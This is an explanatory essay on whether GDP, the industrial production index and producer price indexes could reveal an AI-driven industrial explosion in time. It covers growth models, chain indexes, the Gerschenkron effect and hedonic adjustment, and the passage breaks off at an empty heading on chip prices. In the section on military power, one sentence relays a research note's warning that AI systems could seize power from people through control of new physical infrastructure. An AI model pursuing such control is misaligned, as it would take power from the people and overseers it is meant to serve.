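# Whether National Statistics Could Detect an AI-Driven Surge in Physical Output in Time

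## What a surge in physical output would be and how output is measured

National statistics are the figures that government agencies compile on a country's production, prices, employment and trade. The two main US measures of production are gross domestic product (GDP), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates quarterly, and the industrial production index, which the Federal Reserve, the central bank, estimates monthly. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling roughly every 35 years. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), citing the Stanford economist Charles Jones, reports that neither electrification nor the computer changed that pace. Industrial production has grown more slowly. In May 2026 it was 2.6% above its 2017 average and 1.7% higher than a year earlier (Federal Reserve, 2026).

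Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence and robots could break this pattern. If machines could do all the work of making machines, the production of machinery, energy and materials might double every year or two. Physical output here means the quantity of goods, energy and structures an economy produces, measured in units, tonnes or kilowatt-hours rather than money. A surge means physical output growing far faster than it has historically, doubling in a few years or less. Would official statistics show a surge soon enough for governments to act on it?

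The harm from late statistics depends on how quickly output doubles. At 2% growth, a government whose figures run 18 months behind has an economy about 3% larger than those figures show. If output doubles every year, the economy is 2.8 times as large as the figures show. So the quantity to watch is the warning delay, which is the time from the start of a surge until a published statistic shows it beyond reasonable doubt.

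The clearest reason to care about a surge in physical output is its effect on military power. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, and that a small state with automated industry could field more firepower than a populous one without it. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, also expects trouble within states. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Robots that replace both workers and troops would remove that need, and a tax system that relies on wages would lose much of its base. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, warns that many of the ways AI systems could seize power from people involve control of new physical infrastructure.

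### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar split the surge into stages according to who or what does the physical work. In the first stage, AI systems that can out-think managers and engineers direct human workers, for instance through phones or body-worn cameras that let the software watch a task and give advice in real time. They multiply three rough gains to get a roughly tenfold rise in physical output: about twofold from bringing average workers up to the level of the best, about threefold from running every firm as well as the top ones, and about twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the shorter post version of *The Industrial Explosion*, they expect this rise within a few years.

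The next stage would be robots and factories that can copy themselves. Machines across many plants would together make the parts for more such machines, with no human step. Forethought estimates the copying speed in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing in 2022, which added value equal to about half its stock of physical capital. At that rate, a manufacturing sector that made only more factories would take about two years to double, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly raises that to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one. Both estimates are crude, and Forethought describes its note as a rough draft. The appendix ends with a looser estimate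 of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The note uses this analogy with animals to set a limit on how fast the machines could multiply, but it has no design for them. This stage matters little for a study of statistics, because later figures would be of little help to anyone who had missed the robot factories.

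### Binder's calculation

Binder reaches a similar speed with much better data, taken from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables list what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar of aluminium, or the aluminium that goes into a dollar of aircraft. Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and BEA assembles the answers into tables that now separate 402 industries, though the latest detailed set describes 2017. Companion tables show the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The entries are in dollars, but the industries are narrow enough for the dollars to follow tonnes and kilowatt-hours fairly closely.

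The appendix to the first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind the article, sets out the method. Write *x* for the list of every industry's yearly output. Let *A* hold the inputs that a dollar of output uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment per dollar, and *B* the equipment and buildings that must be in place to make a dollar of output each year. If *c* is consumption, and trade is left aside, then everything the economy makes goes somewhere:

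*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

If consumption is zero and every industry grows at one common rate *g*, the equation becomes (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Solving it gives the fastest possible *g* and the mix of industries that can sustain it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this kind of problem, and Binder calls this maximum rate the Von Neumann growth rate.

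Suppose, using invented numbers, that each dollar of an industry's annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of plant. That leaves 45 cents to invest. Dividing 45 by 75 gives a continuous growth rate of 0.6 a year, so output doubles in about 14 months. Binder solves the same problem for some 400 industries at once, plus two added industries for robots and computing.

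The equation does not include workers. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, because extra factories would stand empty without people to staff them. An economy that can manufacture its own labour does not have this limit. The labour is also cheap, since a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. After allowing for robots, computing, costlier mining and construction delays, Binder calculates a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop.

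That is an upper limit on growth, reached only if people consume nothing beyond what production needs. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people. Growth is roughly proportional to the share reinvested, so this implies a doubling time of about ten months with full reinvestment, near the fast end of the range. If the doubling time with full reinvestment were instead 1.2 years, reinvesting half would lengthen it to about two and a half years. Other assumptions could make growth faster or slower. Production methods that suited human workers in 2017 would suit robots badly, so better methods should speed growth. Cheap oil would run out after a few doublings, and an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would double closer to every two years than every one.

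### The path from today's economy

No economy could start at that speed, because none has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast the mix could change, using a coarser set of 71 sectors. It assumes a planner who puts all spare output into whichever industries speed up growth, while households keep consuming as much as they do now.

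The table counts time from full automation. Machinery and primary metals double within months, since today's output of both is small relative to what rapid growth requires. Construction follows more slowly. Utilities, the sector that supplies electricity and gas, come last because they are already large and power stations require a lot of capital. Because everything needs energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single proxy for the size of the whole economy.

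| Assumptions | Years until utilities output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours, no construction delay | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Plants run around the clock, no construction delay | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, half of output invested, half-year construction delay | 4.3 | 6.6 |

In Binder's summary, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Total production would also take several years to double. The number of robots would grow from near zero to tens of millions, passing 20 million around year four.

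To a minister, the early part of this path would look like an ordinary investment boom. Investors would compete for machinery and building workers, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Idle factories would restart, and factory employment might rise while the boom lasted. Governments usually respond to such booms by trying to cool them down.

The path is also hard to reconcile with the tenfold gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed human labour. In Binder's model, energy production cannot double within the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. A tenfold rise in physical output within a few years would therefore need either far more output from each kilowatt-hour or a much faster expansion of the power supply. The two do not directly contradict each other, because Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI improves how firms work, while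 Binder holds technology fixed. But the tenfold figure counts gains in labour and gives little indication of whether ore, power and machinery would keep up. Binder's path is more useful for testing statistics because it gives dates and quantities for each sector.

### Doubts about the scenario

Everything so far assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that very large productivity gains would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. Binder accepts that AGI is needed and does not argue for when it will arrive. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

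Most economists object instead that some tasks will resist automation and hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a chain of "weak links", in which a single limited task caps total output even if the output of every other task is unlimited. If past patterns of automation continue, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth does explode, but not until around 2060. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the narrower claim that human labour remains a bottleneck, however much computing power there is, if even one essential physical task can never be automated at a finite cost.

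Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. Binder thinks machines will probably be able to do the last task by then. The 20-fold figure assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can do whatever task remains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas raise productivity on all tasks without such targeting. A manufacturing engineer's forum post, *The Economy Is a Graph, Not a Pipeline*, argues that mines, smelters and machine shops could form a nearly self-contained core that grows whether or not hospitals and law firms do. A commenter replied that almost every product is within a few steps of steel, concrete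 or copper wire, so such a core would have to be about as broad as a large country's economy.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes services such as haircuts and surgery as well as goods such as steel. Binder forecasts physical output. Income could grow slowly while physical output grows very fast, provided the weak links are in services and not in mining, metalworking and construction.

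Regulation and slow adoption are the remaining obstacles. Conversable Economist relays Jones's view that changes of this size take a few decades, partly because organisations and politics hold them up. Binder answers that slow adoption delays the surge without stopping it, and that if a state bans the robots, the factories will be built in a neighbouring one. But regulators have stopped profitable technologies before, and nobody can predict from an input-output table whether they will do so again.

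### Value added, real values and the production index

Binder does not convert the forecast into GDP, arguing that a surge would drastically change the prices any conversion needs. Governments cannot avoid this conversion, since GDP is the number they watch.

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Counting only final products avoids double counting. If a mine sells $20 of ore to a steelworks, which sells $50 of steel to a robot maker, which sells a robot for $120, total sales are $190, but that counts the steel twice and the ore three times. Statisticians instead add up value added, which is what each business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. Here that is $20, $30 and $70, which add up to $120, the price of the robot. In principle, BEA can reach the same total by adding up spending on final products or the incomes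 that people and firms earn from production. It must first decide what counts as production, a line that its *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) calls the production boundary. BEA also produces the input-output tables, which its *NIPA Handbook* describes as one of the accounts that show the value added by each industry. Binder's forecast and the official growth rate therefore rely on much of the same data.

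Nominal GDP uses current prices, so it doubles if every price doubles and nothing else changes. Economists therefore prefer real GDP, which removes price changes. Statisticians calculate it by dividing nominal values by a price index called a deflator. If spending on robots rises from $100 million to $150 million while the robot price index falls from 1.0 to 0.5, real robot output rises from 100 to 300. If the index missed the fall in price, measured real output would be only 150. On Binder's path, nominal values would overstate output in the early boom, when machinery prices climb, and greatly understate it later, when machines make machines and goods become very cheap.

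Physical output and real value differ even when price data are perfect. Suppose a country makes only machines and services, and its machine production rises tenfold while the price of a machine falls by nine-tenths.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines produced | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of a machine | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Spending on machines | $100 | $100 |
| Spending on services | $900 | $900 |
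| Nominal GDP | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nominal GDP is unchanged, but growth in real GDP depends on which year's prices statisticians use. At the first year's prices, the second year's output is worth $1,000 of machines plus $900 of services, a rise of 90%. At the second year's prices, output goes from $910 to $1,000, a rise of about 10%. Both calculations are correct, and in both the country has ten times as many new machines. The economist Phil Trammell said on a podcast by the research institute Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". American statisticians use a formula that gives a figure between these two growth rates.

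New products make real GDP even harder to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that new kinds of goods from AI could make GDP seriously ambiguous, while physical growth is easier to measure.

The industrial production index comes closer to measuring physical output than GDP does. According to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*, it measures the real output of factories, mines, and electric and gas utilities, and combines 297 separate series into one number relative to 2017. It excludes services, which far outweighed the machines in the example above, so a surge in goods would move it much more than GDP. The Federal Reserve still has to weight the series by economic value before adding them up, because tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours have no common unit.

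According to the same release, American industry used 76.2% of its capacity in May 2026, so on paper it could raise output by almost a third without new plants. Binder expects idle factories to restart at the beginning of a surge, and this could raise the index a lot while still looking like a strong recovery.

The production index omits several sectors, including farming, transport, trade, finance, government and construction, according to Moody's Analytics. The omission of construction matters most here because Binder's fastest-growing economy relies heavily on it, along with machinery and metals. A wave of factory building would count toward GDP as investment while the work went on. It would affect the production index only through the steel, cement and machinery that builders ordered from domestic producers, and later through the finished factories' output.

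## How the growth of many goods becomes one growth rate

GDP and the industrial production index each reduce the growth of thousands of goods to a single percentage. Statisticians average the growth rates, giving most weight to the things people spend most on. Those weights largely determine how much a surge in the production of machines would raise the headline figure.

### An average weighted by spending

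Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, defines the growth of real consumption as

*g* = Σ *σᵢgᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i*, *σᵢ* is its share of total spending, and Σ means adding up over all goods. The shares sum to one. If machines account for 2% of spending and their quantity doubles, they add two percentage points to growth. If services account for 80% and grow by 2%, they add 1.6 points. Growth in real GDP works the same way, with investment and government purchases among the goods.

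The formula is exact only if prices and quantities change smoothly and statisticians track them at every moment. In practice they get figures once a month, quarter or year, and prices move in between, so they must decide which period's prices to use. Write *p*₀ and *q*₀ for the price and quantity of each good in the earlier year, and *p*₁ and *q*₁ for the same good in the later year. Three indexes are in common use:

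- Laspeyres index = Σ*p*₀*q*₁ ÷ Σ*p*₀*q*₀
- Paasche index = Σ*p*₁*q*₁ ÷ Σ*p*₁*q*₀
- Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index values both years' output at the earlier year's prices, and the Paasche index uses the later year's prices. The Fisher index, which the economist Irving Fisher popularised in 1922, lies between them. BEA's *Estimating Methods* gives an example in which people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in year 1, then 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20 in year 2. The Laspeyres quantity index rises by 20%, the Paasche by 5.9% and the Fisher by 12.7%.

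BEA uses the Fisher index for real GDP. It calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years using only those two years' prices, then multiplies the results together to get a long series, a method called chaining. It calculates quarterly growth using the prices of neighbouring quarters, then adjusts the quarterly figures to agree with the annual ones.

In the earlier example of a country that makes only machines and services, growth was 90% at one year's prices and 10% at the other's. The Fisher index gives 44%.

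The Federal Reserve economist Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, notes that growth in the Fisher index is very close to an average of the goods' growth rates, weighted by each good's share of spending over the two years. The spending formula is therefore a good guide to what BEA publishes, and tonnage has no direct effect on the result.

### One surge under three price paths

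Suppose, using invented numbers, that machines take 2% of spending and their output doubles every year for five years, while output of everything else grows 2% a year at unchanging prices. By the end, the country makes 32 times as many machines a year as at the start. The table shows real GDP growth, calculated with BEA's formula, under three assumptions about machine prices.

| Year | Machine price stays the same | Machine price falls 30% a year | Machine price halves every year |
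|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Total over five years | 72% | 30% | 18% |

In a simple example, an economy's output is worth 100, with machines making up 2 and everything else 98. Machine output doubles each year, and other output grows 2 percent a year. After one year, machines are worth 4 and everything else 99.96, for a total of 103.96. All three indexes show the same growth if prices do not change. By the fifth year, machines make up 64 of a total of 172, so their doubling accounts for most of the growth.

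If the price halves each year, spending on machines stays at 2. In the first year, the Laspeyres index shows growth of 4.0%, the Paasche index 3.0% and the Fisher index 3.5%. Growth then falls slightly because spending on everything else keeps rising, so machines make up a smaller share of the total. Without the surge, the economy would have grown by 10% over the five years.

The same rise in physical output can therefore appear in the statistics as runaway growth or as a mild, steady improvement. The growth rate accelerates only while spending on machines rises faster than other spending. A finance ministry that took notice once growth passed 5% would do so in the second year if machine prices held steady, in the third if they fell by 30% a year, and never if they halved each year. Growth of 3.5% would not look strange either, since US real GDP grew by 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998, according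 to Whelan.

Binder's forecast suggests a mixture of these cases. Early in the boom, machinery prices would climb, so spending on machines would rise even faster than the number of machines, and GDP would accelerate at least as sharply as in the constant-price column. The signal would weaken later, as machines became cheap. This is fairly good news for early warning, although the boom could still be mistaken for an ordinary one.

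### Fixed prices and the Gerschenkron effect

Until 1996, BEA calculated real GDP by valuing every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so measured growth depended heavily on which year it chose. If the machine price halves every year, valuing output at first-year prices would reproduce the constant-price column, with growth of nearly 25% in the fifth year, even though people were spending no more on machines than before. At fifth-year prices, the economy would have grown by only 12% over the whole period.

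Computers made this a practical problem. In the mid-1980s BEA began using a hedonic price index for them, which estimates how much of a price change reflects better quality, and the index showed enormous falls in the price of computing power. Whelan calculated that US growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Output tends to grow fastest for goods whose prices are falling, so an old base year raises measured growth by valuing those goods at their earlier, higher prices. Economists call this substitution bias.

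BEA used to deal with this by moving the base year forward about every five years. Each move lowered published growth for recent years and changed the figures for earlier decades, which BEA called "rewriting economic history". Whelan estimated that the next move would have lowered published growth for recent years by more than two percentage points. In 1995, BEA announced that it would switch to a chained index, whose growth does not depend on the base year. BEA said this would stop long-term projections from overestimating output because of out-of-date weights.

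The computer boom of the 1990s is the closest precedent for a surge in which prices collapse. From 1996 to 1998, US computer output grew by 60% a year, adjusted for quality. Overall growth was 3.8% a year and would have been 3.2% without computers. The difference of 0.6 percentage points implies that computers made up about 1% of spending.

Chaining can also mislead anyone who tries to follow one sector. Components measured in "chained dollars" do not sum to the total, because they are calculated by linking growth rates, not by valuing everything at a single set of prices. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP, as many analysts did, makes computers appear to add 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. Information-processing equipment seemed to rise from 7% to 50% of real equipment investment between 1970 and 1998, but its share of actual spending on equipment rose only from 22% to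 34%. BEA publishes separate tables of each component's contribution to growth, which are the right place to look for a surge in machinery.

The bias from old prices is also called the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whose 1951 study valued Soviet machinery output in dollars. The name comes from figures for American machinery, though, as the World Bank economist Dikhanov (1999) points out in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*. Between 1899 and 1939, US machinery output rose about 15-fold at 1899 prices but only doubled at 1939 prices. Dikhanov calculates a larger gap for US spending on durable equipment from 1959 to 1987, which grew by 26.1% a year at 1959 prices and by 4.7% a year at 1987 prices. Over those 28 years, the first rate compounds to a 660-fold rise and the second to less than a fourfold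 one.

The Soviet Union published growth figures of this kind for decades. Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, explains that planners valued output in the "unchanged prices" of 1926/27. By this measure, industrial production rose more than 11-fold from 1928 to 1950, while the main Western estimates range from threefold to sevenfold. The Gerschenkron effect was one of several causes of the gap. Managers also priced new products at the high cost of their first small batches, during rapid inflation, and kept using those prices after mass production had made the goods cheap. Harrison argues that a chained index would have cut the weight of such products as soon as they stopped being new. A government that valued robots this way could report a surge several times larger than the real one.

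The Fisher index for American machinery would show a rise of about 5.5-fold, but Gerschenkron saw "nothing meaningful" in such a compromise between two true answers. Chaining meets much of this objection, because it never compares 1899 with 1939 directly and prices usually change little from one year to the next. In a surge, however, decades' worth of price change could happen in a single year. In the machines-and-services example, growth in one year lies anywhere between 10% and 90%, and the official 44% is the kind of compromise Gerschenkron disliked. Quarterly comparisons would narrow this range if the underlying price data were also quarterly.

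### Would GDP stay smooth through a jump in AI?

Some AI forecasters argue that real GDP would look smooth even after a sudden leap in what AI can do. Transistors now cost a tiny fraction of their 1960 price, so the vast increase in their output since then counts for little when valued at recent prices. Real GDP therefore mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, such as housing. AI will presumably leave some goods unchanged too, and those goods will dominate the figures afterwards. On this view, the smooth growth of GDP in the past is no reason to expect AI to arrive smoothly.

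The argument applies to growth measured at recent fixed prices, a method American statistics have not used since 1996. They now measure each year's growth at the prices of the time and chain the results together. Suppose machines account for 2% of spending and nothing else grows. If machine output rises tenfold in one year while the price falls by nine-tenths, the later year's prices give growth of 1.8%. The Fisher index gives 9.6%, which is a spike rather than smooth growth. Further price falls would not shrink that spike, because BEA would already have chained it in.

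If the same tenfold rise takes a little over three years, with output doubling and the price halving each year, it adds about 5% in total, or 1.5% a year. A gradual surge in a small sector with collapsing prices could therefore look smooth in the statistics, as computers did in the 1990s. The forecasters are also right that steady GDP growth is weak evidence of steady technological progress. But they are wrong to expect the same smoothness when the jump is sudden or when the goods already take a large share of spending.

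### Trammell's argument

Trammell makes a deeper objection, which would hold even if BEA chained every second and knew every price. Real GDP makes sense when everyone has the same tastes (common preferences) and divides their budget in the same proportions however rich they are (homothetic preferences). The spending formula then tracks a consistent ranking of what people would rather have, and the order in which goods become plentiful makes no difference.

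In reality, rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do. Spending shares therefore depend on which goods have already become plentiful, so total measured growth depends on the order in which goods grow. Suppose machines and services each take half of spending, and over two years machine output doubles and services grow by 10%. If services grow first, they add 5% and machines then add 50%, for a total of 57.5%. If machines grow first, and their abundance raises the share of spending on services to 80%, machines add 50% and services then add 8%. The total is then 62%, even though the country ends up with the same goods.

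In one example, an economy begins with only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good in a day. As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less, so food's relative price falls and spending shifts to music. The quartets' share of spending approaches 100%, and real GDP growth therefore falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and music as well.

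If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further, and the country then has a lower recorded real GDP than a country that has the same food but never had music. More generally, having more goods can lower measured growth under these preferences. If a fixed number of researchers must divide their effort among *n* goods, and full attention would improve one good by 5% a year, each good improves by 5/*n*% a year. A society that invents more goods then has slower measured growth, even though its people are better off.

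Trammell accepts that GDP ranks countries well at any given time, and usually ranks decades well too. But those comparisons are between places and dates along one path of technology, so they don't guarantee that, of two possible futures, the one with faster GDP growth would be better or more dramatic.

In one model, the output of every good eventually explodes while GDP growth never changes. The goods are numbered from zero upwards. At time *t*, every good numbered below *t* is free and available without limit. A good with a number *n* above *t* costs *n* − *t* per unit, so its price falls steadily to zero. Each good can provide only limited satisfaction, and each person has a fixed budget. Trammell finds that people who spend their budget in the best way buy only goods that will become free within the next unit of time, which can be taken as a year.

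If *i* is the time in years until a good becomes free, people buy −log(*i*) units of it. Its share of spending is in proportion to −4*i* log(*i*), and its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(*i* log(*i*)), so the share times the growth rate is 4 for every good. A good half a year from being free grows at about 290% a year. A good less than four days from being free grows at about 2,170% a year, seven and a half times as fast, but its share of spending is seven and a half times smaller. Adding these products over all goods gives GDP growth of 400% a year, for ever. The size of this figure matters less than the fact that it never rises, even as one good after another becomes unlimited.

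In Trammell's example, digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free and effectively unlimited, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this may explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady while individual industries went through revolutions.

If robots can produce everything, including more robots, their annual growth rate is the share of output reinvested times the number of robots one robot can build in a year. Trammell takes octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, as a lower limit on how fast machines might eventually copy themselves, and regards growth at one million to ten million times today's rate as a natural central case under full automation. But the middle half of Trammell's distribution for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times.

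That range assumes full automation. Trammell also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in permanently fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, keeps GDP growth from rising more than tenfold. In the other two-thirds of cases, Trammell gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks below the same level. Together these make the chance of a peak below that level about one half, so Trammell's median is a peak about ten times today's growth rate. Trammell says in the essay that these odds are a personal judgement.

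Trammell's argument matters less for early warning than its examples might suggest. In those examples, consumers have had enough of the fast-growing goods, so spending shifts away from them. But machines that make machines are investment goods, and an economy in the middle of an industrial explosion spends heavily on them. If half of all spending went on machines and factories whose output doubled and price halved every year, the Fisher index would still show annual growth of 41% with everything else unchanged. On Binder's steady path, every industry grows at the same rate, so any set of weights gives that rate. Trammell's effect could hide a surge at the start, while the self-copying sector is still a tiny share of spending, or much later, when people spend most of their income on things that robots do not make quickly.

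### A flawed concept and flawed measurements

These problems differ from errors in the data. Trammell lists several such errors that would distort GDP even if everyone shared the same homothetic preferences. Statisticians observe prices only at intervals. New goods often enter the figures at a price well below what their first buyers would have paid. GDP counts restaurant meals but not cooking at home, and it omits free things such as good weather and health. Trammell calls these mere measurement issues, and better surveys and more frequent price collection could in principle fix them all.

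Path dependence would remain after all the repairs, because no survey can recover the true size of an economy if the answer depends on the order of events. More money for statistical agencies would therefore help with only some of the ways GDP could miss a surge. Returning to fixed prices would not solve the problem either. Trammell points out that if the oceans turned into orange juice, a measure using today's juice price would record explosive growth, even though the main change would be free orange juice at the beach. Trammell recommends choosing a measure for each question, and suggests energy consumption for tracking how fast an economy uses up physical resources.

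### Why measured GDP might rise manyfold anyway

Many growth models support the opposite expectation. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, assess the worry that some goods will always need people. Customers may want a human therapist or teacher, just as chess fans still watch human players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much such tastes would hold down GDP if AI made everything else almost free.

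Their model uses a standard utility function, *U* = (∫*c*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *c* is the consumption of each good and *ρ* is negative. The more negative *ρ* is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one good with plenty of another. With these preferences, GDP growth equals growth in *U*. Let *f* be the fraction of goods that only people can supply. If output of all other goods becomes unlimited, those goods drop out of the sum, and *U* rises by a factor of *f*^(1/*ρ*). The workers who used to make them can then move to the human-only goods, which multiplies output of those goods by 1/*f*. The total gain is a factor of *f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*).

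The table shows how many times larger GDP becomes. The column headings give the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−*ρ*), which measures how readily people switch between goods when relative prices change.

| Share of goods only people can supply | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25% | 4,100 | 128 | 8 |

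Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of 5–10% and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic, which implies growth by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They compare this with the rise in world output since the Industrial Revolution. Even their most pessimistic case is an eightfold increase. They define explosive growth as world output rising by 30% or more in a year, and an eightfold increase averages 30% a year if it takes just under eight years.

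The model only partly answers Trammell, because its utility function is homothetic and so excludes the shifting tastes on which Trammell's examples depend. It shows that a fixed list of human-only goods would probably not hold GDP down, but not what would happen if people kept inventing new things to want. Trammell guesses that growth is about as likely as not to peak at more than ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu also give roughly even odds to explosive growth this century if AI automates nearly all work, though they and Trammell disagree about what GDP would mean in such a world.

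The table also doesn't show how long GDP would take to reach its end point. In the eightfold case, cheap goods alone would only double GDP. The other factor of four comes from displaced workers moving into jobs that only people can do, which could take far longer than building robots. In the meantime, GDP could lag well behind physical output. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that even if human tastes did hold GDP down, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

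## Price indexes and quality adjustment

The growth formulas in the last section take prices as given, but statisticians have to collect them. They divide sales by a price index to get real output, so any error in the index carries over to measured growth. When price changes are small, an index that overstates price growth by one percentage point lowers measured output growth by about one point, but the error grows much faster when price changes are large.

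For machinery and most other goods that businesses buy, BEA relies mainly on the Producer Price Index (PPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes monthly.

### How the producer price index works

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) draws a separate sample of producers for each industry from a list of employers, giving larger businesses a better chance of selection, according to *Producer Price Indexes*, a chapter of its methods handbook. Revenue would be the right measure of size, but BLS often uses employment because those figures are easier to get. An official then asks each selected business to take part, which is voluntary, and narrows its sales in stages to particular products sold to particular kinds of customer on particular terms.

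Sampling by employment works well when big factories have many workers. A highly automated plant could sell a great deal with few workers, and BLS would rarely pick it. The agency weights prices to correct for the odds of selection, so the index would not be wrong on average. But it might depend on very few prices from the plants responsible for a surge.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 50,000 prices a month for the Producer Price Index (PPI). If a company fails to report, BLS assumes that its price moved in line with the others in the same product group. BLS averages the price changes using weights it updates roughly every five years. Since January 2023, those weights have come from the 2017 economic census, so an industry that has grown tenfold since 2017 would count for too little in the headline PPI. This would distort GDP less, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis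 applies separate indexes to detailed product groups.

Price indexes rely mainly on the matched-model method, which follows the price of the same product, from the same seller and on the same terms, from month to month. The method works well for cement but poorly when a manufacturer replaces one model with another, because the difference in price then combines inflation with a change in quality.

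When a product improves, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) prefers to ask the manufacturer how much the improvement cost to make. Its *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) gives the example of a company that replaces a $1.25 steel nail with a galvanised one at $2.00, a price rise of 60%. If galvanising adds 50 cents to the cost, BLS subtracts that from the new price, compares $1.50 with $1.25, and records a rise of 20%.

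Often the company cannot supply such a figure, and BLS may then have to assume that the whole price difference reflects quality. If a manufacturer replaces a $50,000 robot with a more capable one at $35,000, the index then shows no fall in price, and the statistics count the better robot as 30% less output than the old one. The faster an industry replaces its models, the more of its price change the index misses. The IMF's *Item Substitution, Sample Space, and New Goods*, a chapter of a manual for price statisticians, adds that matched models can also fail because the sample stops representing the market or because wholly new goods appear.

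### Putting a price on quality

Asking about costs is least useful for computers, which become better and cheaper to make at the same time. For computers, BLS uses hedonic regression, which treats a product as a bundle of features and uses the prices of many products on the market to estimate what buyers pay for each feature.

BLS built one regression model of desktop computer prices from 2,022 prices and specifications gathered from manufacturers' websites. It estimated that each extra gigabyte of memory added $25.77 to the price and each extra gigahertz of quad-core processor speed added $373. If a manufacturer raises the memory in a $1,000 computer from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes and keeps the price the same, BLS subtracts $38.66 for the extra 1.5 gigabytes from the new price. It then compares $961.34 with $1,000 and records a price fall of 3.9%, whereas a comparison without the adjustment would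 show no change.

Another version of the method estimates the price change directly. It pools products from two periods and fits an equation such as

ln(*price*) = *a* + *b* ln(*performance*) + *δD*

where *D* is 0 for products on sale in the first period and 1 for those in the second. The term *b* captures how much more buyers pay for better performance. What remains, *δ*, is the change in price at a given level of performance. If *δ* is −0.438, the price fell by about 35%, since *e* to the power −0.438 is 0.645.

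### Falling chip prices that the index missed

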